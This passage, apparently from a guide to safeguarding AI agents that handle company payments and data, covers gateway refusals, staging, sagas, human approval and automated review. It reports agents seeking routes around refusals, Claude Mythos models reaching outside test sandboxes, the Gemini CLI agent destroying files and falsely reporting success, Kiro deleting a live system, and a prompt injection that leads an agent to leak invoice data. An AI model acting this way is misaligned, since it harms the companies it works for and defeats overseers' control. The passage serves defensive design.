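A model that has learned to work around failed steps may also try to work around the gateway's refusal. Workarounds are sensible when a file is missing or a search returns nothing. But "permission denied" means the company has already decided against the action, and the agent should stop trying to achieve the same side effect by any route.

The people who write the rules can cover only the routes they think of. An agent that looks for another way after each refusal is in effect searching for the routes they missed, even if it is only trying to finish its task. The refusal may also be the first sign of a problem, such as a changed bank account, and a person should see it while there is still time to act. If the rule is out of date and the payment is proper, someone in the finance department should change the rule or approve the payment, even though the supplier has to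 wait a day.

When the gateway blocks an action, only that attempt has to end. If it blocks payment for the cartons, the agent can report the case and carry on with the next invoice.

Anthropic has measured how often its models exceed their access. It built more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could complete only by leaving the sandbox. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%.

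That is a large improvement between closely related models. The scenarios were built to tempt the models, so 3.1% is not an estimate for everyday work, and crossing a weak boundary differs somewhat from continuing after an explicit refusal. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models, except its sister model Fable 5.2, to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

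A similar test suggests that written instructions can help a good deal. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) found that recent Claude models reached outside a weakened sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, on a broader measure that includes merely looking. The rate fell to about 2% or less when the prompt described the sandbox and its rules (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue*, 2026). The instructions also told the model to stop and raise the matter when a task needed access it did not have (Clubic, *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*). With the same instructions, the older Mythos 5 still went outside in nearly a quarter of cases. A company that switches models can therefore get very different behaviour from the same prompt.

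Giving the models a tool to report weaknesses to the sandbox's operators also cut the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points. The invoice agent could have a similar tool that sends a refused payment, with the reason, to a queue in the accounts department. The refusal message should make clear that a rule blocked the payment and that the system has not broken down, since a model that receives only "request failed" has little reason to stop.

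The gateway can also enforce the stop. One of AWS's example rules forbids a transfer if the gateway refused an earlier call in the same session within the past three minutes. The company could forbid any payment in a session for several hours after a payment fails. If each invoice has its own session, this rule would freeze only that invoice. Because a "forbid" rule overrides a "permit" rule, a later approval would not lift the freeze, and staff would have to start a new session for the payment.

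AWS records a refused call and a failed tool as the same kind of event, so an ordinary fault would also trigger the freeze. That would be a nuisance after a trivial fault, but it would probably help with the carton payment. If the gateway recorded the bank's time-out as an error, it would refuse the agent's second request for $11,904, and someone could check with the bank before trying again.

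## Delaying, staging and reversing actions

A gateway allows or refuses each call when the agent makes it, before anyone can tell whether the rest of the task will succeed. A company can also let the agent keep working but postpone the commit, so that a mistake discovered an hour later is easy to correct. If the company can't postpone the commit, it can at least prepare a way to reverse the action before the agent takes it.

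### Drafts and dry runs

The simplest method is to let the agent prepare an action that a person or another program carries out. An agent that can save emails but not send them could draft one to every supplier without any being sent. Similarly, in a dry run, the tool lists the changes it would make to records without making them. If the invoice agent is about to give 3,000 invoices the wrong cost code, the dry run lists 3,000 changes, and the length of the list may be enough to alert someone.

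Railway, the cloud provider in the PocketOS deletion, has a similar feature. As Abdelwahab explains, it collects changes to a project and shows how they differ from the live system. The user can discard any change, and the rest take effect only when the user deploys them.

A list is less useful for a long task, because later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that applies an agent's file changes to a shadow copy. The agent sees its own changes when it reads a file, but nobody else does. At the end of the task, Cordon either copies the changes to the real files or discards the shadow copy. In one test, the agent ran a cleanup command inside a folder it was allowed to change, so a rule about folders would have permitted the command. The shadow copy showed that the command would delete more files than the company's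 policy allowed, and Cordon discarded the deletions.

Cordon protects only changes that go through the shadow copy. A bank transfer, for example, has no shadow copy. Cordon either blocks tools that it cannot stage or records that they acted outside its protection.

### Delayed deletion and protected backups

With delayed deletion, a deleted record disappears from view at once, but the system keeps it for a fixed period in case someone wants it back. Railway delays the deletion of volumes by 48 hours. Abdelwahab explains that it now delays the deletion of backups too, because a single call by the agent had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable.

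The length of the delay should depend on when somebody will next check the agent's work. If an agent deletes the supplier records at 6.40 on a Friday evening, a 48-hour delay before permanent deletion ends at the same time on Sunday, before the accounts staff return. A 72-hour delay covers an ordinary weekend but leaves staff only Monday to notice the loss, and they would lose that day too if it were a public holiday. The agent also must not have permission to shorten the delay or empty the bin.

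Backups last longer, provided the agent cannot use its credentials to delete them, as it could at PocketOS. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recommends read-only backups and three ways of keeping a history: a journal that records each operation before it happens, stored versions of the data, and logs that programs can add to but not overwrite.

Vanlightly also doubts that an agent should repair damage it has caused. In one case, a user asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had worked and tried to move the files there one by one, which destroyed them. It then listed the old folder, found it empty and reported success. When the user asked it to reverse the move, it looked for the files in the missing folder. The agent's history was false, so a repair based on it could only fail. A person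 or program could have restored the files from a backup without relying on that history.

### A queue for outgoing actions

Backups can restore a company's own data, but they can't recall an email that has been sent. Cordon therefore holds messages and other calls that leave the company in a queue, called an *outbox*, until the whole task has passed its checks. Each entry includes the destination, the content, the earlier results the content came from, and whether anyone has authorised it. If the task fails its checks, Cordon cancels everything still in the queue.

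Waiting until the end lets the checks cover several steps together. In Chen and colleagues' main example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to the support team. Each call is reasonable on its own, but the message may include the secret from the summary. A filter that searches outgoing text for the exact key can miss a reworded version, whereas Cordon has a record that the message came from the logs.

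Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without protection, the agent completed the prohibited action in all 45. Cordon stopped every one before it took effect. Versions of nine kinds of existing defence, each tried on five workflows, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five too late. The researchers designed the workflows around risks that only become visible across several steps, which is what Cordon checks for, so its perfect score probably overstates how well it would do on ordinary work.

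If the outbox program crashes, it may be unclear whether it had already sent a message. Cordon resends the message only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it leaves the case for someone to review.

### Sagas

Some tasks cannot wait for one final release, because a later step needs the real result of an earlier one. An agent cannot book a hotel for the right night until an airline has confirmed the flight. The usual method for such tasks comes from databases, where a *transaction* is a group of changes that must either all take effect or all be undone. A long transaction locks records that other users need. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, each of which takes effect immediately. The system guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions repair the part that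 ran.

Each step T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on has a matching compensation C₁, C₂, C₃. If T₃ fails after T₁ and T₂ have run, the system runs C₂ and then C₁. It works backwards because later steps often depend on earlier ones. Suppose the invoice agent creates a record for a new supplier and then attaches a payment schedule to it. Deleting the supplier record first could leave a payment schedule with no supplier.

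Each step in a saga takes effect as soon as it finishes, so other people can see and use the result of T₁ while T₂ is still running. If T₁ sends an email, the compensating action C₁ can't unsend it and can only send an apology.

### How Atomix combines the two

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines a saga with an outgoing queue. It sits between the agent and its tools. Each tool has an adapter, a short piece of code that identifies the records a call touches, marks the call as reversible or irreversible, and supplies a compensation if there is one. Atomix runs reversible calls immediately. It holds irreversible calls in the queue and notifies the agent that they are there. It can also hold back changes to the company's own files, so that they need no compensation if the task fails.

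A group of calls then goes through four steps:

1. **Record.** Atomix notes every record that the agent reads and every side effect that it causes or requests.
2. **Seal.** When all the calls have returned, the harness closes the list. If the agent tries to add another call to the group, Atomix rejects it and aborts the group.
3. **Check for earlier work.** Atomix waits until no earlier task can still change any record on the list.
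4. **Commit or abort.** On a commit, Atomix releases the queued calls and accepts the reversible ones as final. On an abort, it discards the queued calls and runs the compensations in reverse order.

The third step uses sequence numbers to determine when a group may commit. Every call gets the next number in a sequence, and a group's number *e* is the highest among its calls. Each record *r* has a number called its *frontier*, *f(r)*. The harness may raise *f(r)* to *n* only when every group numbered below *n* that touches *r* has finished. A group may commit when *f(r) ≥ e* for every record it has read or changed.

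Atomix also keeps a version number for each record. If one group reads a record and another group then changes it, Atomix aborts the first group and schedules a retry, because the agent may have based its decision on outdated facts.

### The invoice with and without a failure

Suppose a member of staff has phoned the carton supplier and confirmed the new bank account. The agent now makes three calls:

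| Number | Call | What Atomix does | If the group aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Correct the invoice from $12,400 to $11,904 | Runs it at once | Restores $12,400 |
| 42 | Email the supplier that the money will arrive on Monday | Holds it | Discards it |
| 43 | Schedule the payment for Monday | Runs it at once | Cancels the payment |

If all three calls return normally, the harness seals the group, which is numbered 43. But the exceptions agent is still working on the same invoice under number 38, so the invoice's frontier cannot rise above 38 and the group has to wait. When the exceptions agent finishes without changing anything, the harness raises the frontier to 43 and the group commits. The email goes out, and the corrected amount and scheduled payment remain in place. If the exceptions agent had put the invoice on hold instead, the invoice's version number would have changed, and Atomix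 would have cancelled the payment, discarded the email and restored the old amount.

Now suppose the third call fails because the bank rejects the account number. Atomix discards the email and restores the invoice to $12,400. There is no payment to cancel. In an ordinary saga, the supplier would already have an email promising money on Monday, and someone would have to write again to withdraw the promise. (After a timeout, by contrast, there might be one.)

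The agent could not have held its original email, which asked the supplier about the missing twenty cartons, until the end of the task, because it needed the reply to finish. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend grouping the smallest set of actions that must succeed or fail together, which is usually one phase of the work. Here the question to the supplier would be one group, and the three calls after the reply would be another.

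### What the Atomix experiments found

Mohammadi and colleagues first tested how GPT-4.1 recovered from faults in simulated customer service tasks for a shop. They made each tool call fail with a fixed probability, sometimes after the call had taken effect. They counted a run as a clean success only if the agent completed the task and left no duplicates or unrepaired changes.

Atomix succeeded cleanly in 57% of runs when 30% of calls had faults. Checkpoint replay, which reruns the workflow from a saved state, succeeded cleanly in 53%, and six other methods did so in 0 to 7%. Each method had only 30 runs, so Atomix had just one more clean success than checkpoint replay. When 10% of calls had faults, the rates were 73% for Atomix, 63% for checkpoint replay and 23 to 40% for the other methods.

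The other methods' weak results depend partly on the test. A method that locks records, logs changes and rolls them back scored only 3% in the shop at the higher fault rate, but it scored 48% on website tasks with GPT-5, where Atomix scored 57%, and 32% on desktop tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, where Atomix scored 37%. The timing of faults also matters. When faults in the shop came in bursts of three, affecting about 12% of calls, Atomix succeeded in 67% of runs and an agent with no protection succeeded in 60%. Real outages often come in bursts, so a company might gain less from Atomix than in the headline comparison.

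In a separate experiment, the agent asked to send an email, and the task then had to be aborted for one of five reasons, such as a failed tool or an outdated record. Each method went through 100 trials per reason, giving it 500 chances to wrongly release an email.

| Method | Invalid emails released, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation alone (a saga) | 400 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly classified | 300 |
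| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Atomix released none of the invalid emails and, like every other method, delivered all 500 valid ones. Two other methods also released no invalid emails once the researchers had written the necessary code for the email tool, but Atomix needed less code, about 17 lines per tool compared with 30 to 50.

For each reason, a method released either all the emails or none, so the percentages in this experiment are not error rates. The 400 means that compensation alone failed for four of the five reasons. The result that matters most in practice is the wrongly classified email, which Atomix sent at once because its label allowed it. No later step could recall it. The queue is ordinary code and should work equally well with any model, but only if someone has labelled the tools correctly.

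### Several agents and one record

Atomix's check for earlier work is meant for cases where several agents work on the same record. Mohammadi and colleagues had four agents work on one order, some to cancel it and others to change its delivery address. Without coordination, the agents had about five conflicts per run, in which one agent changed the order using information that another had already made out of date. Locking the order during each call barely helped, because an agent would read the order, release the lock while it decided what to do, and then update an order that had since changed.

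Neither Atomix nor a lock held for an agent's whole task had any conflicts in 100 runs, but the lock also delayed agents working on different orders. In a larger simulation with 64 agents, a single shared lock made each task wait an average of 2.4 seconds, while Atomix caused no wait. When GPT-4o-mini made the decision between reading and writing, uncoordinated agents had three conflicts per run in groups of four and seven in groups of eight, while Atomix again had none.

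An accounts department has the same problem if one agent corrects an invoice while another is preparing to pay the old amount. Atomix would catch this only if both agents' adapters listed the invoice as a record they touch. When the researchers deliberately made the adapters' lists too narrow, Atomix allowed 66 conflicts in 200 trials. Lists that were too broad caused no conflicts, so it is safer for an adapter to list too many records than too few, though this causes some waiting.

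Atomix does not check whether an action makes sense. In another test, it committed all 22 invalid actions, but it committed none after the researchers added a separate check before the commit. A forged account number would therefore pass through all four steps unless a gateway rule or a person stopped it.

### Who supplies the compensation

In some systems, a model works out how to reverse each step. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) pairs every operation with a compensating action and records which operations depend on which. If an operation fails, SagaLLM uses these dependencies to choose what to reverse. Separate agents check the plan and its results, because Chang and Geng do not consider a model reliable at finding its own errors.

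Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, argue that SagaLLM leaves too much to the model, including the choice of compensations and the details each one needs. RAC relies on a log of completed tool calls instead. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then prompts a model for an alternative tool. If neither works, ordinary code runs the compensation for each completed call in the log, latest first.

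Developers can register these compensations in advance, for example by pairing "book flight" with "cancel flight" and specifying that the cancellation needs the booking's reference number. A tool's author can also put the pair in the tool's MCP description, so every agent using the tool has it. If nobody has registered a pair, RAC uses a model to find one.

Perera and colleagues compared the two systems with a plain agent and with an agent whose prompt explained how to recover. In three tests, something went wrong that the task description had not mentioned. The table gives successes out of three runs, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with GPT-5.4.

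| Test | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily | 0, then 0 | 3, then 3 | 1, then 1 | 3, then 3 |
| Machines fail permanently | 0, then 3 | 0, then 3 | 2, then 0 | 3, then 3 |
| The third of three bookings fails | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 1, then 0 | 2, then 0 |

RAC did best overall, but with the stronger model, no system succeeded in any run of the task in the last row. That task is a textbook case for a saga, where the system must cancel the first two bookings and leave nothing behind. Perera and colleagues suspect that the model made things up, though three runs are too few to be sure.

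On easier tasks, the systems differed mostly in how much time and how many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) they used. In customer service for an airline and a retailer, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded at least 97% of the time. In one planning task, both succeeded in all three runs, but SagaLLM took 646 seconds and about 250,000 tokens, compared with 15 seconds and 10,000 tokens for RAC. SagaLLM tends to make a new plan when something unexpected happens, which can cause it to reverse steps that were fine. In an extra run without limits, it went through ten rounds of planning and performed about 34,000 unnecessary compensations.

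These results come from RAC's developers, who had to modify SagaLLM's published code to get it to run. The tests also do not really compare registered compensations with ones chosen by a model, because RAC asked a model for the compensations in most of them. A version with registered pairs succeeded in all six runs of the two machine tests with Gemini. The developers reported no such result for the three bookings, where registered pairs would have mattered most.

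*EvoUndo* gives more direct evidence about reversals written by a model. Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a model 600 tasks that involved changing an agent's own settings and tools, and asked it for a way to undo each change. Of the 478 changes that achieved their purpose, 197 (41%) had an undo that failed to restore the earlier state when tested under varied conditions. Many reversals work only if the old value was saved before the change.

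Asking the model to try again repaired none of the 197 failures. Most were impossible to repair with the available commands, which could not, for example, restore files. After the researchers added the missing commands, the model repaired 142 of the 143 failures that had depended on them. A company may therefore repair more failures by giving its tools good undo functions than by asking a model to work around poor ones. It can also test each undo function on a copy of its systems before launch, which is impossible if a model devises the undo after the failure.

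When RAC finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. The invoice agent should not copy this default. Perera and colleagues chose it so that harmless tools would not cause errors, but a bank transfer has no compensating action either. During a rollback, RAC would skip the transfer and could then report that it had reversed everything. The safer default is to stop and give a person a list of the unreversed steps.

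### When the reversal fails

A compensation is itself a tool call, so it can fail like any other. The bank's system may be down, or the agent's permission may have expired. The outcome can also be ambiguous, as Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*. If the request to cancel a scheduled payment times out, the company does not know whether the payment will go ahead on Monday. Researchers have tested failures during compensation less than other faults. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) lists them, but its experiments cover only failures around the original action.

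At a minimum, the system should accurately report what it failed to reverse. Atomix labels each aborted action as clean, leaked or unresolved. In a simulation where some compensations failed, its labels were right in all 600 trials. With labelling turned off, it wrongly reported 36 trials as clean. Accurate labels let staff deal with such failures on Monday instead of discovering them when a supplier complains.

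RAC adds an account of the rollback to the model's history so that the agent, too, has an accurate record. Otherwise, the history would still show the payment as scheduled, and the agent might tell the supplier that the money was coming.

*DART* (2026) distinguishes a rollback that is mechanically possible from one that is still valid given what has happened since. If the invoice agent reserves cash for the cartons and another agent then uses the updated cash forecast to approve a loan repayment, releasing the reservation does not restore the earlier situation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) similarly notes that when agents work at the same time, reversing one agent's steps may require coordination with the others.

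### What others see in the meantime

Atomix runs reversible calls immediately, so outsiders may see a change before it is reversed. Suppose the supplier can see the status of its invoices on a web page. The agent marks the carton invoice as approved, and ten minutes later Atomix aborts the group and restores the old status. If the supplier saw the approval in that time and shipped another order because of it, restoring the status does not undo the shipment. The company should hold back changes to any status that outsiders can see until the commit, as it would an email.

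Holding back every action would prevent early visibility, but the agent would then have to work without confirmations, since a hotel, for example, does not reserve a room for a request that is still waiting in a queue. Mohammadi and colleagues accept early visibility so that agents can work with unmodified outside services.

### Two final actions at two companies

Suppose the invoice agent has to pay the supplier by immediate transfer and also place a non-refundable order for the missing twenty cartons with another firm. Atomix can hold both calls until every check has passed, but then has to release them one after the other. If the transfer goes through and the second firm rejects the order, the company has a *partial commit*, in which one irreversible action has happened and the other has not.

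Software on the company's side cannot rule this out. The bank and the second firm would both have to support a shared procedure, such as *two-phase commit*. In the first phase, each promises that it can carry out its part and reserves whatever it needs. If both promise, each carries out its part in the second phase. Ordinary email systems and most companies' web services don't support such procedures. Atomix retries the failed action a limited number of times, then stops and records which action happened and which did not.

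The order of release still matters. Atomix releases queued calls in the order the agent requested them, and the agent may not have planned that order. If it requested the "we have paid you" email before the payment, the email goes out first and will be false if the payment fails. The company should set the order in the harness so that the email goes out only after the bank has confirmed the payment. For the transfer and the carton order, it would make sense to start with whichever action would do less harm if the other failed. That is probably the transfer, since the company owes the supplier the money anyway.

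## Human approval of consequential actions

A queue can hold the carton payment until Monday, but someone still has to check whether the supplier really changed banks and then decide whether to approve the payment. That decision protects the company only if it covers the payment the agent actually sends.

### What an approval should contain

Suppose the invoice agent messages a finance manager on the Friday evening, "OK to pay the carton supplier?", and the manager replies "yes". The manager may be thinking of the supplier's usual bank account. But the answer could equally cover $11,904 to the account in the email, and could cover it twice. A sound approval leaves much less open:

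| Part | For the carton payment |
|---|---|
| Exact action and arguments | One payment of $11,904 for this invoice, to the account ending 4402 |
| Evidence | The warehouse received 480 cartons at $24.80 each. The account number comes from an email, and the company's supplier record has a different one |
| Consequence if wrong | The company can ask for the money back but cannot force its return |
| Person entitled to decide | A finance manager with authority over payments of this size, who did not set up this one |
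| Expiry | Monday at 5 pm, or when the payment goes out, if that is sooner |

A manager who saw all this would probably want someone to phone the supplier first. The harness or gateway should fill in the action and the evidence from its own records, because the agent's description may be wrong. The exceptions agent, for example, had already reported the new account as cleared. Many products show much less, and some ask only "Allow this action?", which leaves users essentially guessing, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

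Any later change to the action should void the approval. The manager agreed to send one amount to one account, and software cannot tell which changes would have altered that decision. The correction from $12,400 to $11,904 looks harmless because it saves the company money, but it arrived in the same email as the new account number. If approvals remained valid after changes, a fraudster could also get an honest request approved and then alter it. To prevent this, the system can compute a short code, called a hash, from all the action's arguments and store it with the approval. If even one digit of the account number changes, the hash changes and the payment no longer matches the approval.

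New evidence should have the same effect. If the warehouse recounts and finds 470 cartons, the manager should review the approval again. The expiry time covers changes that nobody records by preventing the agent from using a forgotten approval three weeks later.

Sometimes the approver wants to correct the request. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets a person either confirm an action or change its parameters before it runs. If the person changes the parameters, the approval should cover only the corrected version.

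The evidence that an action should be refused may lie several steps before the approval request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by connecting the file to the invoice rows copied into it earlier.

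Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, on one of four approval screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
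| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, because the adjusted estimate is a reduction of 7.9 percentage points with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The consequence statement made no difference when the problem depended on a chain of several steps, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests on either screen.

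### Choosing what needs approval

Nobody can examine every call this closely, so the company has to choose which ones need approval. It can base that choice on an action's value, its reversibility, its novelty (for example, whether the company has paid this account before) and the running total of similar actions.

Deciding which actions need approval takes more than one test. Every supplier payment is hard to reverse, so a rule based on reversibility alone would send the manager every $40 courier bill. A rule based only on a $10,000 threshold would let through a $6,000 payment to an account the company has never used. A reasonable rule for the invoice agent would require approval for the first payment to any new account, whatever the amount, and for any payment above $10,000.

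That second limit is easy to get around. The agent could pay $11,904 as two payments of $5,952, and neither would need approval on grounds of value. This can happen without anyone intending it, since a supplier may invoice each delivery separately, or an agent may try smaller amounts after a refusal. A fraudster who knows the limit can send invoices for $9,900.

A running total closes this gap. The payment system adds each new payment to everything the company has paid to the same account in the past 30 days. It must also count payments still in progress, as a gateway's spending cap does. The first $5,952 payment passes, but the second brings the total to $11,904 and needs approval. The system should keep a total for each supplier too, since a fraudster can provide several account numbers. The approver also needs to see the earlier payments, because the second $5,952 looks harmless by itself.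 But a large regular supplier will exceed the limit every month, so finance staff will have to set higher limits for suppliers whose normal volume they know.

Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that tracks an agent's earlier actions and the origin of each file. It caught 69 of 80 violations that became visible only across several steps, but only 16 without its record of earlier steps. When the monitor could block calls, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 attacked runs, compared with 52 without the monitor. The agent also completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks, 100 of 120 instead of 104. The study did not test split payments.

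The company should set the thresholds itself, because models are inconsistent about when to ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) had ten models judge whether an agent should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse, and then carry out some of the same tasks with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often when doing a task than when judging it, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference to the models' judgements, which is a bad sign for an agent that writes to suppliers. But three of the models scored between 97.3% and 100% when a written policy determined the right answer, so clear thresholds help even before a gateway enforces them.

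Actions other than payments also need rules. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that deletions, credentials, permission changes and external messages can each have a different form of oversight, as long as someone explicitly assigns one.

### Separation of duties and the Kiro outage

Under what accountants call *separation of duties*, one person enters a payment and another releases it. An agent can defeat this control unnoticed if it acts with one employee's permissions and asks that same employee for approval, because one person has then both requested and approved the action.

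In December 2025, Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro reportedly deleted and recreated the environment of a customer-facing Amazon Web Services (AWS) system, causing a 13-hour interruption. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. According to the Financial Times, AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators, and the engineers who let Kiro make the changes did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer.

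Amazon rejects this account. It attributes the interruption to user error, a misconfigured role, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It describes the event as extremely limited, affecting only AWS Cost Explorer, a cloud spending tracker, in one of 39 regions. No customers contacted Amazon about it. Amazon also says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

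The two accounts differ on who or what was to blame, but both are consistent with the lack of a required second approver. An engineer's access allowed a large change, Kiro could use that access, and apparently nobody else had to agree. By default, Kiro asks the developer using it for authorisation, so that request would not have involved a second person. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

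For the invoice agent, the approver should not be anyone who gave the agent its task, set its limits or can edit suppliers' bank details. A manager who could both change a supplier's account number and approve the payment could, acting alone, defeat the check against the company's records. The exceptions agent cannot serve as the second person either, given how it cleared the new account.

### Approval fatigue

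A second person adds little if they approve everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of these requests were probably for harmless commands, so the high rates do not prove that users were careless.

An experiment in the later article is stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

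The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they may have cared less than they would at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because the article promotes a feature that replaces these requests. But low stakes alone would not explain why refusals became rarer as sessions went on.

Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did much better, refusing 45% of unsafe requests even with the most minimal interface. But reviewing requests was their only task, and half of the requests were unsafe. Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding work done and saw one dangerous request among many ordinary ones, much as a busy finance manager would come across a forged invoice.

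People who check an agent's output carefully may still approve its actions with little scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

Reviewers often don't realise that they have missed something. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes produced a hidden defect which passed the visible checks. The participants fixed 28 of 71 these defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on the others, so time spent was a better guide to success than confidence.

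An interface designed to help people find errors in an agent's work can make them more overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), such an interface raised people's confidence, especially when they were wrong.

### Fewer approvals and automated review

One response is to ask reviewers for approval less often. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource that each request uses up. Turan warns that an attacker could exhaust it by flooding the reviewer with requests.

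Larger decisions also seem to get more attention. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may need correcting more often, but people were evidently reading many of them. However, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the arguments of a later call. For example, a manager who approves "pay this week's matched invoices" has not seen any account numbers. An accounts department could instead approve a daily list of exact amounts and accounts, with new accounts at the top, and have the system pay only what is on the list.

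Another response is to let software review the requests. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks potentially harmful calls and blocks those that seem dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. It reads the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers. By 12 November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

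Auto mode did somewhat worse in an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, missing 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. An automated reviewer could make the same mistake with a similarly vague instruction such as "pay the supplier". Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

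The main objection to automated review is that someone must still answer for the action. If $11,904 goes to a fraudster, the auditors will ask who decided to pay, and the company cannot hold a model responsible. Laws in other areas also rely on people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites the right to human intervention in Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation and the oversight requirement in Article 14 of its AI Act.

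The objection is sound, but it does not mean that a person must approve every payment. A manager who approves 300 requests in an afternoon is formally responsible but has checked almost nothing. For routine payments, software could apply the rules while a named manager takes responsibility for them and regularly checks the results. For the first payment to a new account, a named person should decide whether to approve it and have enough time to decide properly.

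*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several ways to prevent rubber-stamping. Reviewers can form their own judgement before they see a recommendation, and give a written reason whether they agree or refuse. The company can limit their workload and audit a sample of their approvals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

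A company could also borrow Anthropic's method and send approvers fake payment requests with wrong account numbers, which the system would never pay. It would have to do this regularly, because participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues caught 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

### Using an approval only once

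Under the gateway's approval rule, the agent could pay twice on one approval if the bank's reply got lost and the agent asked again. Many systems represent an approval as a single-use token, but that may not prevent the second payment. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system may reject the used token and then issue a fresh one for the same approval, which the paper calls *semantic replay*.

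Their system, CapLease, keeps a permanent record of the approval itself. The record identifies the action by the person who authorised it, the operation, its complete arguments and its target. It also identifies the particular confirmation that the person gave, and sets an expiry time and a budget *b*, the number of times the action may happen. For the cartons, *b* = 1. The approval then passes through three states:

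1. **Issued.** CapLease creates the record. If the agent asks again under the same confirmation, it gets the existing record back, with no new budget.
2. **Prepared.** Just before the payment, CapLease checks the details and marks the approval as in use. It does this in one indivisible step, so if two requests arrive together, only one succeeds. It also creates an idempotency key for the payment.
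3. **Committed.** The bank returns a receipt with the same key, and CapLease marks the approval as spent.

The manager can revoke the approval only while it is in the issued state. If the program crashes after preparing the payment, the record is still marked as prepared on restart. This status doesn't show whether the bank paid, so CapLease resends the request with the original key. A bank that recognises the key returns the first result and does not pay again.

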